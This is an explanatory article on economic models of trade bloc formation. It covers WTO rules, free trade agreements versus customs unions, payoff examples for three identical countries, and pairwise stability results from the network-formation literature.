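# Stability concepts and sequential games as models of trade bloc formation

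## Trade blocs and two ways of predicting which will form

A trade bloc is a group of countries whose governments tax imports from one another less than imports from everyone else, or not at all. Examples include the European Union and the bloc formed by the United States, Canada and Mexico. Since the early 1990s, trade economists have argued about whether governments that can sign such agreements with any partner they choose will keep signing them until every country trades freely with every other, or stop at a few rival blocs.

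Economists have two ways of predicting which trade blocs will form. Some test whether any government, or group of governments, would want to change a given pattern of agreements. Others model a negotiation, with rules on who may make which offer and when, and work out how self-interested governments would act. The two methods can give opposite answers for the same three countries, even when those countries are identical to one another.

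### Tariffs, the MFN rule and its exception

A tariff is a tax on imports. A large importing country has a selfish reason to charge one, because foreign exporters cut their prices to keep their sales and in effect pay part of the tax. *Bilateralism, multilateralism, and the quest for global free trade* (Saggi and Yildiz, 2009) uses a three-country model. When a country in the model raises its tariff on one of its two suppliers, the price at home rises by a third of the increase, and the price the supplier receives falls by the other two thirds. No government in the model wants to cut its tariff alone, so liberalisation requires an agreement in which each government gives up its tariff in return for the others doing the same.

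Governments have made such bargains since 1947 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and since 1995 within the World Trade Organization (WTO). The GATT opens with a ban on discrimination. Under the WTO's *Article I*, an advantage that one member grants to a product from any country must go "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from every other member. This is "most favoured nation" (MFN) treatment, and an MFN tariff applies equally to all trading partners. About 72 percent of world goods trade still takes place on MFN terms, according to the WTO's director-general (Xinhua, *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10*, 2026). Two years earlier the share was 80 percent, according to the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger (冯, *WTO报告推演三种未来情景*, Yicai, 2026).

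Trade blocs discriminate against outsiders by design, which is legal because of an exception in WTO rules, *Article XXIV*. The exception covers two kinds of bloc, and in both the members drop tariffs on each other. Members of a free trade agreement (FTA) each set their own tariffs on outsiders, while members of a customs union (CU) set a common external tariff. Both kinds of bloc must free "substantially all the trade" between members. No member of an FTA may charge outsiders higher tariffs than it did before. The rule for a customs union is looser, requiring only that the common tariff be no higher "on the whole" than the members' separate tariffs were. Countries that start from different tariffs are unlikely to reach a common one unless some of them raise theirs.

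A country in an FTA can sign a further agreement by itself, but a country in a customs union cannot, because dropping its tariff on a newcomer while its partner keeps one would break the common tariff. *Regional Trade Agreements* (Freund and Ornelas, 2009) explains that because FTA members set their own tariffs on outsiders, they need rules of origin to stop outsiders' goods from entering through the member with the lowest tariff.

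Governments mostly choose FTAs. The WTO's *Regional Trade Agreements Database* listed 383 agreements notified and in force in June 2026. An undated WTO breakdown of the notifications counts 349 for FTAs and 17 for customs unions, excluding those for countries joining an existing bloc. These figures understate the importance of customs unions, since the largest bloc, the European Union, is one.

### Building blocs or stumbling blocs

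The economist Jacob Viner showed in 1950 that freeing trade with only one partner can do harm. Suppose a country charges every supplier a tariff of 3 per unit. Country C sells a good at 10 and country B sells it at 12. With the tariff, C's good costs buyers 13 and B's costs 15, so they buy from C. If the country then signs a free trade agreement with B, B's good costs 12 and C's still costs 13, so importers switch to the less efficient supplier. On each unit that the country was already importing, buyers save 1 and the treasury loses 3. Economists call this switch trade diversion. An agreement can also do good through trade creation, in which imports from a partner replace more expensive production at home. Freund and Ornelas reviewed the empirical work and found that creation mostly outweighs diversion.

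It is harder to determine how one trade agreement affects the next. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati framed the debate by asking whether blocs are building blocks or stumbling blocks on the way to global free trade. Pessimists argue that members get used to their privileges. Car makers in one member country and steel makers in another may each profit from a protected joint market, and then lobby against a wider deal that they would once have supported. Optimists argue that outsiders will want to join. In Richard Baldwin's "domino" account, exporters shut out of a bloc press their own government to join it. Each enlargement hurts the firms still outside, so the bloc keeps growing for as long as its members admit newcomers.

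The effects of the MFN rule can support the optimists' case. If two countries cut tariffs on MFN terms, a third gets the lower tariffs without offering anything in return, so it has a reason to stay out of the deal. Saggi and Yildiz show that staying out is less attractive when the two can sign a discriminatory FTA instead. In some of their cases with unequal countries, global free trade is stable only because governments can discriminate.

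Saggi and Yildiz test arguments like these precisely by comparing a world in which governments can sign bilateral FTAs with one in which they can liberalise only multilaterally. Lake (2016), in *Free Trade Agreements as dynamic farsighted networks*, sorts the results as follows.

| | Free trade reached if FTAs are banned | Free trade not reached if FTAs are banned |
|---|---|---|
| **Free trade reached if FTAs are legal** | weak building bloc | strong building bloc |
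| **Free trade not reached if FTAs are legal** | strong stumbling bloc | weak stumbling bloc |

An FTA causes free trade to fail only in the "strong stumbling bloc" cell and causes it to succeed only in the "strong building bloc" cell.

WTO economists estimate that if FTAs replace multilateral cooperation, global GDP in 2050 would be 6.9 percent below the baseline, while stronger multilateral rules would add 2.9 percent, Xinhua reported. In the FTA scenario, Staiger told 陈 (2026) in *独家专访WTO首席经济学家*, countries form separate camps with their natural trading partners, and the camps stop cooperating with one another. He presented these as scenarios, not forecasts. It is disputed whether governments that are free to sign what they like would stop at separate camps.

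The historical record cannot settle how free trade agreements (FTAs) affect multilateral trade negotiations, because there has been only one run of GATT and WTO negotiations and nobody can observe how it would have gone with fewer FTAs. Researchers therefore have to rely on theory more than usual, and Freund and Ornelas concluded that its answers often depend on modelling choices, including the bargaining protocol and the equilibrium concept.

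### From a given pair to a whole network

Early models did not explain which countries form a bloc. Paul Krugman (1991) assumed a world already divided into blocs and asked how welfare changed with their number. Philip Levy (1997) and Pravin Krishna (1998) asked whether a given pair of countries would sign an agreement, and whether they would still accept a global deal afterwards. In Levy's model, governments follow the median voter, who can gain so much from a bilateral agreement that a global one becomes a loss. In Krishna's, governments care about their firms' profits, which free trade would compete away. Both models take the pair as given, so they do not explain why those two countries came together or why the third did not make a deal first. Saggi and Yildiz remarked in 2009 that much of the literature still did not derive the equilibria of a game that fully specifies how agreements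 arise. By then, others had begun to address the gap. Raymond Riezman (1999) used the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. Goyal and Joshi (2006) and Furusawa and Konishi (2007) treated agreements as links in a network, and Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2007) modeled a leading country bargaining with two others in sequence. Chochua, Lake and Willmann (2026), in *Plurilateral Trade Agreements*, add deals that cover a single sector on MFN terms, which gives 31 possible networks for three countries.

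The list is much shorter if countries A, B and C can form only FTAs. Two countries are linked if they have an agreement, and a network is the full list of links. Each of the three possible links is present or absent, so there are eight networks of four kinds.

| Kind of network | Example | How many | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | no links | 1 | all three countries without an agreement |
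| One agreement | A–B | 3 | A and B insiders, C outsider |
| Hub and spoke | B–A–C | 3 | A hub, B and C spokes |
| Complete | A–B, A–C, B–C | 1 | all three countries in global free trade |

A country can therefore be in one of six positions: without any agreement, insider, outsider, hub, spoke, or in global free trade. The hub sells tariff-free in both other markets, while each spoke still faces a tariff in the other spoke's market. When countries are identical, six payoffs, one for each position, describe everything a government cares about. Chochua and colleagues note that customs unions cannot overlap. This rules out the hub and spoke positions, so a union of two can only stay as it is, dissolve, or take in the third country.

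Most of this literature keeps to three countries because the number of possible networks grows very quickly as countries are added. With *n* countries there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, and the number of networks is 2 raised to that power. Four countries can form 64 networks, and ten can form more than 35 trillion.

### Testing a network and playing a game

To make predictions, a model needs both payoffs and a solution concept, which is the rule for selecting the outcomes it predicts.

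One type of rule tests finished networks. A network is stable if no change that governments could make would benefit everyone who must agree to it. The rules differ in which changes they consider and how they evaluate them. Pairwise stability considers one link at a time. Coalition-proofness lets larger groups rearrange several links together, provided that the group's own members would not then upset the new arrangement. Under farsighted concepts, governments judge a change by where it would eventually lead. None of these tests models the order of negotiations, so a network can pass even if no plausible series of negotiations would produce it. Several networks can also pass at once.

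A sequential game needs far more detail than a stability concept. Lake's model allows at most one agreement per period, a limit he defends by pointing out that negotiations are slow. Diplomats began work on the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1988, for example, and it entered into force in 1994. Within each period, countries take turns making proposals in a fixed order. A country can propose a bilateral FTA, which needs the partner's consent, or a move straight to global free trade, which needs every country's consent. If a recipient refuses, the turn passes to the next country. Countries cannot cancel agreements. The solution of such a game is a path through the networks of agreements, and it may depend on the order of proposals or on how patient the governments are.

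The announcement game that Saggi and Yildiz use lies between these two approaches, because it specifies the moves but all the governments move at once. Each of the three governments names the partners it wants, and an FTA forms between any two that name each other. Nash equilibrium, the most familiar solution concept, is too weak for this game. It requires only that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If no government names anyone, a single government that names a partner achieves nothing, because the partner has not named it back. The empty network, with no FTAs, is therefore a Nash equilibrium whatever the payoffs, even if all three governments would gain from free trade. To avoid such predictions, economists use concepts such as coalition-proofness, which let governments change their announcements together.

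### Threats that nobody would carry out

When moves come one after another, Nash equilibrium has a different defect. Take two countries, A and B, that already have an agreement. A is thinking of signing with C, and B threatens to cancel its agreement with A if that happens. Suppose that the payoffs are these:

- A does not sign: A gets 4 and B gets 5.
- A signs and B keeps its agreement: A gets 6 and B gets 3.
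- A signs and B cancels: A gets 2 and B gets 1.

There are two Nash equilibria. In one, A signs and B keeps its agreement. In the other, B plans to cancel if A signs, so A does not sign. Neither can gain by changing only its own plan, because signing would lower A's payoff from 4 to 2, and B loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out.

B's threat is not credible, because once A has signed, B gets 3 by keeping its agreement and 1 by abandoning it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out this threat because it requires strategies that are optimal from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. We find such an equilibrium by working backward from the last move. A can foresee that B would keep its agreement, so A signs and gets 6 instead of 4.

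Economists solve sequential models of trade negotiation in the same way, but with more steps. They ask what two spokes would do, then what an insider would do knowing how the spokes will behave, and finally what the three countries would do at the start.

### Why begin with identical countries

Real trading partners are unequal, and inequality can easily explain why free trade fails. In Lake's model with one large country and two smaller ones, the large country may veto a global deal because it would be opening its big market in return for access to small ones. This result shows little about how negotiation works, since the large country would object under almost any procedure that gave it a veto.

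That explanation does not apply when the three countries are identical in size, endowments, technology and tastes. Each gets a third of the world total both under global free trade and with no agreements, so if free trade makes the total larger, all three gain equally. If their governments still fail to reach free trade, the reason must be strategic. It must lie in what a country can gain along the way as an insider or a hub, and in what it expects the others to do next.

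According to Freund and Ornelas's summary of the studies, bilateral deals between willing pairs always end in free trade if countries are symmetric and governments maximise social welfare. Saggi and Yildiz found the same with their coalition-proof test. Lake later showed that three identical countries can stop permanently at a single FTA if their governments are patient enough, although all three would have agreed to free trade had FTAs been illegal. He traces the difference from Saggi and Yildiz's result to two sources. His governments look ahead through a sequence of deals, whereas theirs announce once. His FTA members also earn more than they would under global free trade, which is not so in Saggi and Yildiz's trade model. Because the payoffs and the solution concept both changed, one has to hold the payoffs fixed and vary the solution concept to learn how much each contributes.

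## What each position is worth: two numerical examples

The payoffs for the six positions come from two trade models. In the first, the endowment example, governments choose their own tariffs to maximise national welfare, and a country does better under free trade than as an insider. In the second, the profit example, each government cares only about its own firm's profit, and tariffs stay at a fixed level. In this model, a country does better as an insider than under free trade.

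### The endowment example

The first model originated in Bagwell and Staiger's *Regionalism and Multilateral Tariff Cooperation* (1997), which studied a world of three countries in which two compete to export to the third. Saggi and Yildiz adapted it to study which agreements form.

There are three countries, A, B and C, and three goods that carry the same names. Each country owns none of the good that bears its name and one unit of each of the other two. Country A therefore imports good A from B and C, and exports good B to B and good C to C. Nobody produces anything, so trade only decides who consumes what. In every country, consumers buy α − *p* units of a good at price *p*, where α is the price at which they would stop buying. (A further good, which every country has in plenty, settles any trade imbalance.)

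Suppose A charges a tariff of *s* per unit on good A from B and *t* per unit on good A from C. Sellers in B must earn the same at home as they do in A after paying the tariff. If the good costs *p* in A, it therefore costs *p* − *s* in B and *p* − *t* in C. The world has two units of good A, and the three countries together consume them:

(α − *p*) + (α − *p* + *s*) + (α − *p* + *t*) = 2

This gives *p* = α − 2/3 + (*s* + *t*)/3. Country A then imports (2 − *s* − *t*)/3 units, and B exports (1 − 2*s* + *t*)/3. B exports less when the tariff on its own goods rises, and more when the tariff on C's goods rises.

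A country's welfare is its consumer surplus plus its sellers' income plus its tariff revenue. On the good it imports, consumer surplus is half the square of its imports. On a good it exports, the sum is also simple. If B exports *x* units, its consumers keep 1 − *x*, which gives them a surplus of (1 − *x*)²/2, and its sellers earn α − 1 + *x* on their one unit. The two add up to α − 1/2 + *x*²/2. The part without *x* is the same in every network, so it drops out of every comparison. What remains is

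payoff = (imports)²/2 + tariff revenue + (exports to one country)²/2 + (exports to the other)²/2.

### Optimal tariffs and tariff complementarity

With no agreements, the MFN rule requires A to charge B and C the same tariff *t*. A imports 2(1 − *t*)/3 and collects *t* times that amount in revenue, so its own market is worth (2/9)(1 + *t* − 2*t*²) to it. This value is largest at *t* = 1/4.

If A signs a free trade agreement with B and keeps a tariff *t* on C alone, A's own market is worth (4 + 2*t* − 11*t*²)/18, which is largest at *t* = 1/11. A therefore cuts its tariff on C by almost two thirds, although the agreement does not require it to. Economists call this tariff complementarity.

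The cut is in A's own interest for two reasons. First, a tariff on C's goods raises the price of good A in country A by a third of the tariff. When A also taxed B's goods, its treasury collected the difference between what buyers paid and what B's sellers received. Now that B's goods enter free, B's sellers receive the higher price, so A loses on its purchases from B part of what it gains at C's expense. Second, buyers can now switch from C to B. A tariff on both suppliers reduces C's exports by a third of the tariff, but a tariff on C alone reduces them by two thirds, which also reduces the revenue.

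Some evidence suggests that real governments behave this way. Kuenzel and Sharma (2021) used tariff data for 2000 to 2011 and found that when the share of a country's imports coming from agreement partners rises by 10 percentage points, its MFN tariffs fall by about 0.4 points. The effect comes from countries with deeper agreements, which cover more fields of policy. It is much weaker than in the example, where the partner's share of imports rises by only 7 points, from 1/2 to 4/7, and the tariff drops from 1/4 to 1/11.

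In this model a government's best tariff depends only on its own agreements, because each country imports a different good. An outsider therefore still charges 1/4. A spoke, like an insider, has one partner, so it charges 1/11 on the other spoke. A hub charges no tariff. There are therefore three kinds of market, and the table gives the value of each in thousandths.

| Whose market | Tariffs | Worth to the importer | Worth to each exporter |
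|---|---|---|---|
| Country without an agreement, or outsider | 1/4 on both | 250.00 | 31.25 (sells 1/4) |
| Insider or spoke | 0 on partner, 1/11 on the other | 227.27 | partner 66.12 (sells 4/11), the other 37.19 (sells 3/11) |
| Hub, or any country in free trade | none | 222.22 | 55.56 (sells 1/3) |

### Payoffs in the endowment example

Each position combines one home market with two export markets. The last column shows the gain over having no agreements, also in thousandths. Small mismatches in the final digit come from rounding.

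| Position | Own market + two export markets | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 222.22 + 66.12 + 66.12 | 354.45 | 41.95 |
| Free trade | 222.22 + 55.56 + 55.56 | 333.33 | 20.83 |
| Insider | 227.27 + 66.12 + 31.25 | 324.64 | 12.14 |
| Outsider | 250.00 + 37.19 + 37.19 | 324.38 | 11.88 |
| Spoke | 227.27 + 55.56 + 37.19 | 320.02 | 7.52 |
| No agreement | 250.00 + 31.25 + 31.25 | 312.50 | 0 |

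The hub ranks first because it sells tariff-free in two markets where its only rival pays a tariff. If the two spokes sign an agreement with each other, the hub's gain falls by half, from 41.95 to 20.83. Trade economists call this loss concession diversion.

The outsider gains almost as much as the members, even though it signs nothing and keeps its own tariff at the level that suits it best. It gains because the members' tariffs on it fall from 1/4 to 1/11. Its exports to each member rise from 1/4 to 3/11 of a unit, despite competing against a rival that pays no tariff.

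A spoke is worse off than an outsider. An outsider that signs with one of the insiders gains 18.37 in the new hub's market, where its goods now enter duty-free. It loses 22.73 at home, where it removes its tariff on the hub's goods and, as a result, most of its tariff on the other country's goods. Nothing changes in the third market, so the net loss is 4.36.

An insider earns 8.69 less than it would under free trade. It earns 5.05 more at home and 10.56 more in its partner's market, but 24.31 less in the outsider's market, where the tariff is still 1/4. The appendix to Saggi and Yildiz's working paper gives a total gap four times as large, but this is a misprint, since a later proof in the same appendix has the right figure.

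Other kinds of agreement give different numbers in the same model. *The Farsighted Stability of Global Trade Policy Arrangements* (Berens, Chochua and Willmann, 2024) models a customs union whose members choose their common tariff jointly. With identical countries, they set it at 1/5. Each member considers that its tariff on the outsider helps its partner's exporters, which FTA members ignore because they set tariffs separately. A union member gains 18.75, less than the 20.83 from free trade, and the outsider loses 22.50. Saggi and Yildiz also allow two countries to cut their tariffs together on MFN terms, which lowers those tariffs to 1/7. The two countries gain 4.46 each, and the third, which benefits from the lower tariffs without cutting its own, gains 19.13. Depending on what the other two sign, being left out can therefore be a country's worst outcome or its third best, after being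 a hub and free trade.

### The profit example

The second model is an oligopoly in which governments value only profit, as in Krishna's *Regionalism and Multilateralism* (1998). Lake gives the version used here. Each of the three countries has one firm. The firms make the same good at no cost and sell it in all three countries, where buyers take 1 − *p* units at price *p*. Each firm chooses how much to sell in each market, taking the other two firms' quantities as given. Every country charges a tariff of τ = 0.1 on imports from countries with which it has no agreement.

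The tariff has to come from outside the model. If a government cared only about its firm's profit and could choose its tariff, it would raise the tariff until imports stopped, because the firm always gains from weaker competition at home.

A firm that pays a tariff *c* in some market does best by selling *x* = *p* − *c* there. If the tariffs that the three firms pay in that market add up to *T*, total sales are 3*p* − *T*. These must equal the demand of 1 − *p*, so *p* = (1 + *T*)/4 and

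*x* = (1 + *T* − 4*c*)/4.

The firm's profit in the market is (*p* − *c*)*x*, which is just *x*². To avoid fractions, it is easier to work with 4*x*, the bracket in the formula, and to report profits multiplied by 16. With τ = 0.1, the brackets are:

- **Market protected against both foreign firms:** 1.2 for the home firm and 0.8 for each foreign one.
- **Market open to one partner:** 1.1 for the home firm and for the partner's firm, 0.7 for the third.
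- **Market open to both:** 1.0 for every firm.

Squaring and adding over a firm's home market and its two export markets gives the payoffs.

| Position | Own market + two export markets | Profit × 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.0² + 1.1² + 1.1² | 3.42 |
| Insider | 1.1² + 1.1² + 0.8² | 3.06 |
| Free trade | 1.0² + 1.0² + 1.0² | 3.00 |
| No agreement | 1.2² + 0.8² + 0.8² | 2.72 |
| Spoke | 1.1² + 1.0² + 0.7² | 2.70 |
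| Outsider | 1.2² + 0.7² + 0.7² | 2.42 |

The hub again ranks first, for the same reason as before. The outsider has dropped from fourth place to last. Members no longer lower their tariffs on it, so an agreement only hurts it, because its firm faces a stronger rival in both markets and sells less in each. This is trade diversion in Viner's sense, and it is why an agreement can be so profitable for the members' firms. Krishna concluded that agreements that divert more trade are more likely to win political support.

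A spoke earns slightly less than a country with no agreement. It gains in the hub's market, where its bracket rises from 0.8 to 1.0, but its own market opens to the hub's firm, and in the other spoke's market its firm competes against a hub firm that pays no tariff.

The largest change from the endowment example is that insiders now earn more than they would under free trade. This is the exclusion incentive: the two members prefer their own agreement, with the third country outside, to a world in which all three trade freely. For a general tariff τ, an insider's profit times 16 is 2(1 + τ)² + (1 − 2τ)². Expanding the squares gives

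2 + 4τ + 2τ² + 1 − 4τ + 4τ² = 3 + 6τ².

Free trade gives exactly 3, so the insider's advantage over free trade is 6τ², which is positive at every tariff above zero and equals 0.06 at τ = 0.1. An insider's three brackets, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8, add up to 3, just as they do under free trade, so its firm sells the same total amount. But it sells more in two markets and less in the third. Profit in each market is the square of sales there, so the same total earns more when it is divided unevenly.

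The advantage is only about 2 percent of the free-trade profit, but the order of the six positions is the same at every tariff below 1/3, the level at which an outsider's firm would stop exporting to the members.

### The world total

Adding up the three countries' payoffs shows how much there is to share in each kind of network.

| Network | Endowment example (gain, thousandths) | Profit example (profit × 16) |
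|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 8.16 |
| One agreement | 36.16 | 8.54 |
| Hub and spoke | 56.99 | 8.82 |
| Complete (free trade) | 62.50 | 9.00 |

Every added agreement raises the total in both examples, and free trade gives the most. In the endowment example, the world has two units of each good to divide among three groups of consumers with the same tastes, so the best division gives each group two thirds of a unit. Only free trade achieves this, because any tariff makes the importing country consume less than that.

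In the profit example, free trade has the largest total profit only while the tariff is below 2/11 (about 0.18), so it does at a tariff of 0.1. Above 2/11, a hub and its two spokes together earn more profit than three free-trading countries do. When welfare also includes consumers' gains and tariff revenue, free trade gives the largest world total at any tariff, because the good costs nothing to make and the world gains whenever people consume more of it.

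In both examples, the world as a whole is worse off if countries stop short of free trade, but in the profit example two insiders would lose by moving to it.

### Which trade models have the exclusion incentive

Politics explains at most part of the difference between the two examples, with governments serving consumers in one and firms in the other. If governments in the oligopoly model also count consumer surplus and tariff revenue, and the tariff stays fixed at τ, an insider's gain over free trade becomes (2τ − 11τ²)/32. This is still positive for any tariff below 2/11, including 0.1.

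The insiders' advantage over free trade disappears when these governments also choose their tariffs. According to Lake's formulas, the outsider then charges 3/10 and the insiders charge 1/7 on the outsider's goods. An insider's welfare is 0.449, compared with 0.469 under free trade. The outsider's tariff is so high that the insiders would rather remove it by letting the outsider in.

The same change has the opposite effect in the endowment example. WTO members promise not to raise their tariffs above agreed ceilings, called bindings. Suppose negotiators lower the ceiling to some *b* between 1/11 and 1/4. The insiders want to charge only 1/11, so the ceiling does not constrain them, but the outsider has to cut its tariff to *b*. The insiders' loss in the outsider's market, compared with free trade, shrinks from 24.31 to 1,000 × (2*b* − *b*²)/18, while their gains at home and in each other's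 markets stay at 15.61. Once *b* falls below about 0.15, they prefer to keep the outsider out.

Nken and Yildiz, in *Implications of multilateral tariff bindings on the formation of preferential trade agreements*, found this reversal in a related model. They pointed out that Saggi and Yildiz's finding that countries have no incentive to exclude others holds only while countries are free to set their optimal tariffs, so successful multilateral tariff cuts can create an exclusion incentive. Similarly, Lake, Nken and Yildiz (2018), in *Tariff Bindings and the Dynamic Formation of Preferential Trade Agreements*, found that outsiders hold back the expansion of an agreement by free riding when tariff ceilings are high, whereas members hold it back when ceilings are low.

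Free choice of tariffs does not always remove the incentive to exclude a country. In *External Trade Diversion, Exclusion Incentives and the Nature of Preferential Trade Agreements*, Missios, Saggi and Yildiz (2014) reverse the pattern of trade, so that each of three identical countries exports one good and imports two, and two countries compete to buy each good. Members of an agreement then sell more to each other and less to the outsider. Because a country that imports less has less to gain from a tariff, the outsider voluntarily lowers its own. The members benefit from both this lower tariff and open access to each other's markets, and they earn more than under free trade whether they form an FTA or a customs union.

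For three identical countries, the models compare as follows.

| Trade model | Tariffs | Do insiders earn more than under free trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment model, FTA or customs union | chosen by governments | no |
| Endowment model, FTA | low ceiling on all tariffs | yes |
| Oligopoly, governments value profit | fixed | yes, at every tariff |
| Oligopoly, governments value national welfare | chosen by governments | no |
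| Two importers competing for one exporter's good | chosen by governments | yes |

Differences between countries can bring back the incentive to exclude. Lake shows that in the oligopoly with national welfare and chosen tariffs, the two larger countries want to exclude the third when the market sizes are 1.35, 1.25 and 1. The incentive also appears in the endowment model for some combinations of unequal market sizes.

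It is hard to tell from trade data which case is closer to reality. Lake cites a 2010 study by Chen and Joshi, which found that two spokes of the same hub are about four times as likely to sign an agreement as an insider and an outsider are. He takes this as support for the exclusion incentive, because an insider has privileges to protect, unlike a spoke. But we would expect the same pattern in the endowment example, which has no exclusion incentive, because two spokes gain 13.31 each by signing, while an outsider that signs with an insider loses 4.36. An insider and an outsider may therefore have no agreement because the insider wants to protect its privileges, or because the outsider is better off without one.

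## Pairwise stability

Pairwise stability, the stability test trade economists use most, comes from a paper about networks in general, *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996). The paper models which networks people will form when they can make and break links as they choose. Its examples include friends and co-authors, but its main assumption also suits trade agreements: both parties must consent to a link, and either can end it alone.

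### The definition

Let *g* be a network, and let *u*ᵢ(*g*) be the payoff of country *i* in it. Write *g* + *ij* for the same network with a link between *i* and *j* added, and *g* − *ij* for the network with that link removed. The network *g* is pairwise stable if

1. for every link *ij* in *g*, *u*ᵢ(*g*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*g* − *ij*) and *u*ⱼ(*g*) ≥ *u*ⱼ(*g* − *ij*), and
2. for every pair *ij* without a link in *g*, if *u*ᵢ(*g* + *ij*) > *u*ᵢ(*g*), then *u*ⱼ(*g* + *ij*) < *u*ⱼ(*g*).

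A set of trade agreements is pairwise stable if no country gains by cancelling one of its agreements and if, whenever one country would gain from a new agreement, the other would lose. If one would gain and the other is indifferent, they sign.

Applying the test requires only the payoffs. There are no strategies, so no government has a plan or responds to anyone else's. There is also no time, so each government compares its payoff now with its payoff immediately after the change, without asking what others will do next. The test covers only one link at a time, so at most two countries act together. Two countries cannot sign with each other and drop their other partners in the same move, and a country cannot leave two agreements at once.

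Jackson and Wolinsky chose pairwise stability partly because it is a weak test. A network that fails it because one country wants to cut one link also fails any test that allows that cut along with other changes. Stronger tests can rule out too many networks. In their co-author model, no network passes if any two people may cut any of their links at the same time, because two co-authors gain by dropping everyone else.

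### Identical countries with one firm each

Goyal and Joshi (2006), in *Bilateralism and Free Trade*, applied the test to any number *n* of identical countries. Each country has one firm, and the firms compete by choosing how much to sell in each market, as in the profit example. Unlike in that example, governments maximise national welfare, and the tariff between countries without an agreement is so high that firms can sell only at home and in partner countries.

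An agreement has three direct effects on a country that signs it. Its firm faces a new competitor at home and gains access to a new market abroad, and its consumers pay less. The agreement also indirectly hurts the firms of the country's existing partners, which earn less in a market that now has one more seller. This is the concession diversion described earlier.

We choose units so that buyers demand 1 − *p* at price *p* and production costs nothing. If *k* firms sell in a country, each sells 1/(*k* + 1) and earns 1/(*k* + 1)² there.

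| Firms selling in the country | Consumer surplus | Profit of each firm there | Consumer surplus + home firm's profit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no agreements) | 0.1250 | 0.2500 | 0.3750 |
| 2 | 0.2222 | 0.1111 | 0.3333 |
| 3 | 0.2813 | 0.0625 | 0.3438 |
| 4 | 0.3200 | 0.0400 | 0.3600 |
| 5 | 0.3472 | 0.0278 | 0.3750 |

The last column explains most of the result. When a country opens its market to a first partner, it loses 1/24 (about 0.042) at home, because the home firm loses its monopoly and consumers gain less than the firm loses. Every later agreement raises the country's welfare at home, even before counting the new profits abroad, because the home firm already shares the market with foreign firms and the newcomer takes part of its sales from them. Goyal and Joshi stress that this concession diversion hurts existing partners but makes the next agreement more attractive to the country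 that signs it.

It follows that a country with at least one agreement always wants another. Global free trade is therefore pairwise stable for any *n* ≥ 3, because two countries that cancelled their agreement would each still have at least one other partner and would want to sign again.

Two countries without any agreements also want to sign with each other, since each would lose 0.042 at home and earn 0.111 abroad. Any pairwise stable network must therefore link all the countries that have agreements to one another, and at most one country can have no agreements.

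### The isolated country

That leaves one other candidate, in which *n* − 1 countries all have agreements with each other and one country has none. These countries want to sign with the isolated country, so the pattern is stable only if the isolated country refuses.

If the isolated country signs, it always loses 1/24 and gains the profit its firm would earn in the partner's market, which depends on how many firms already sell there. With three countries, the partner's market has two firms, and the isolated country's firm would earn 1/16, so the country signs. With four countries, the partner's market has three firms, and the firm would earn 1/25, slightly less than 1/24, so the country refuses. With more countries, the gain is smaller still. The isolated-country pattern is therefore stable whenever there are four or more countries.

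The isolated country would prefer global free trade to isolation. With four countries, its welfare is 0.375 and each of the three members gets 0.469, while all four would get 0.480 under global free trade. To get there, the isolated country would have to sign three agreements, and the first would lower its welfare. Pairwise stability only compares networks that differ by one link, so the pattern is pairwise stable even though every country would be better off under global free trade.

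The initial tariff level also matters. In *Farsightedly Stable FTA Structures*, Nakanishi (2011) studied the same trade model with tariffs close to zero before any agreement. Short-sighted governments then settle only on global free trade. When the tariff is low, foreign firms already compete in the isolated country, so its firm has no monopoly to lose.

### Profits, consumers and the kind of competition

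Many governments care more about firms than about consumers, so Goyal and Joshi also gave consumer surplus and profit different weights.

If only consumers count, global free trade is the only pairwise stable network, because every agreement lowers prices. If only profits count, free trade is still stable, but so is the empty network. When two isolated firms open their markets to each other, each gives up a profit of 1/4 at home and gets 1/9 in each of the two markets, for a total of 2/9. The empty network stays stable as long as consumer surplus is weighted less than 2/7 as heavily as profit.

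Between these two, a world divided into rival blocs can also be stable. Goyal and Joshi give an example with eight countries whose governments care only about profits. One stable network has a bloc of five and a bloc of three, with every pair inside each bloc linked. If a country from each bloc signed an agreement, the one from the bloc of five would gain 0.040 abroad and lose 0.007 at home, so it wants to sign. The one from the bloc of three would gain 0.020 in a crowded market and lose 0.023 at home, so it refuses. Two blocs of four would not last, because countries with equally crowded markets gain by signing with each other. Goyal and Joshi found the unequal blocs consistent with a world that contains the European Union, the North American bloc and the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN).

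May (2008), in *Is Bilateralism Consistent with Global Free Trade?*, objected that real governments can leave several agreements at once. He kept Goyal and Joshi's trade model but let a country cut any number of its links together. Global free trade is then unstable if governments put enough weight on profit, because a firm with a monopoly at home can earn more than one that sells everywhere against many rivals. With three countries, the monopolist earns 0.25 and the free-trading firm 0.1875, and a country leaves both of its agreements if its government gives consumer surplus less than two fifths of the weight it gives profit. With equal weights, global free trade remains stable.

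The result also depends on firms competing on quantity. Goyal and Joshi point out that if firms compete on price instead, one foreign rival is enough to push the price down to cost, so a country has no reason to sign a second agreement. If each country has two or more such firms, no country has a reason to sign even one agreement, and the empty network is the only stable network.

### Tariffs that governments choose

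These results assume a fixed tariff on outsiders. Goyal and Joshi found that when governments choose the tariff, each agreement leads a country to lower its tariff on those left out, as in the endowment example. They proved less in this case because the calculations are much harder. Free trade is still pairwise stable, but they could show that it is the only stable network only when comparing symmetric networks, in which every country has the same number of agreements. In their simulations with 100 countries, countries nearly always wanted another agreement.

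With three countries, a single bilateral agreement is not symmetric, so this proof does not cover it, but it can be checked with the formulas. They give the tariffs of 3/10 and 1/7 quoted earlier and a welfare of 0.4408 for the outsider, which would fall to 0.4401 if it signed with one of the insiders and became a spoke. The outsider is slightly better off refusing, so a single agreement is pairwise stable, as is free trade. If the tariff is instead fixed at a level that stops trade, the outsider signs.

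The difference arises because the outsider sells more to both members when they lower their tariffs on it, without having to open its own market. It then gains less from signing an agreement, but would still lose as much as before from opening its market.

### Differentiated goods

Furusawa and Konishi (2007), in *Free trade networks*, reached the same result without assuming identical goods or a single firm in each country. In their model, countries trade many varieties of industrial goods, each made by one firm that sets its own price. When the countries are identical, global free trade is pairwise stable, and it is the only stable network if the varieties are not close substitutes.

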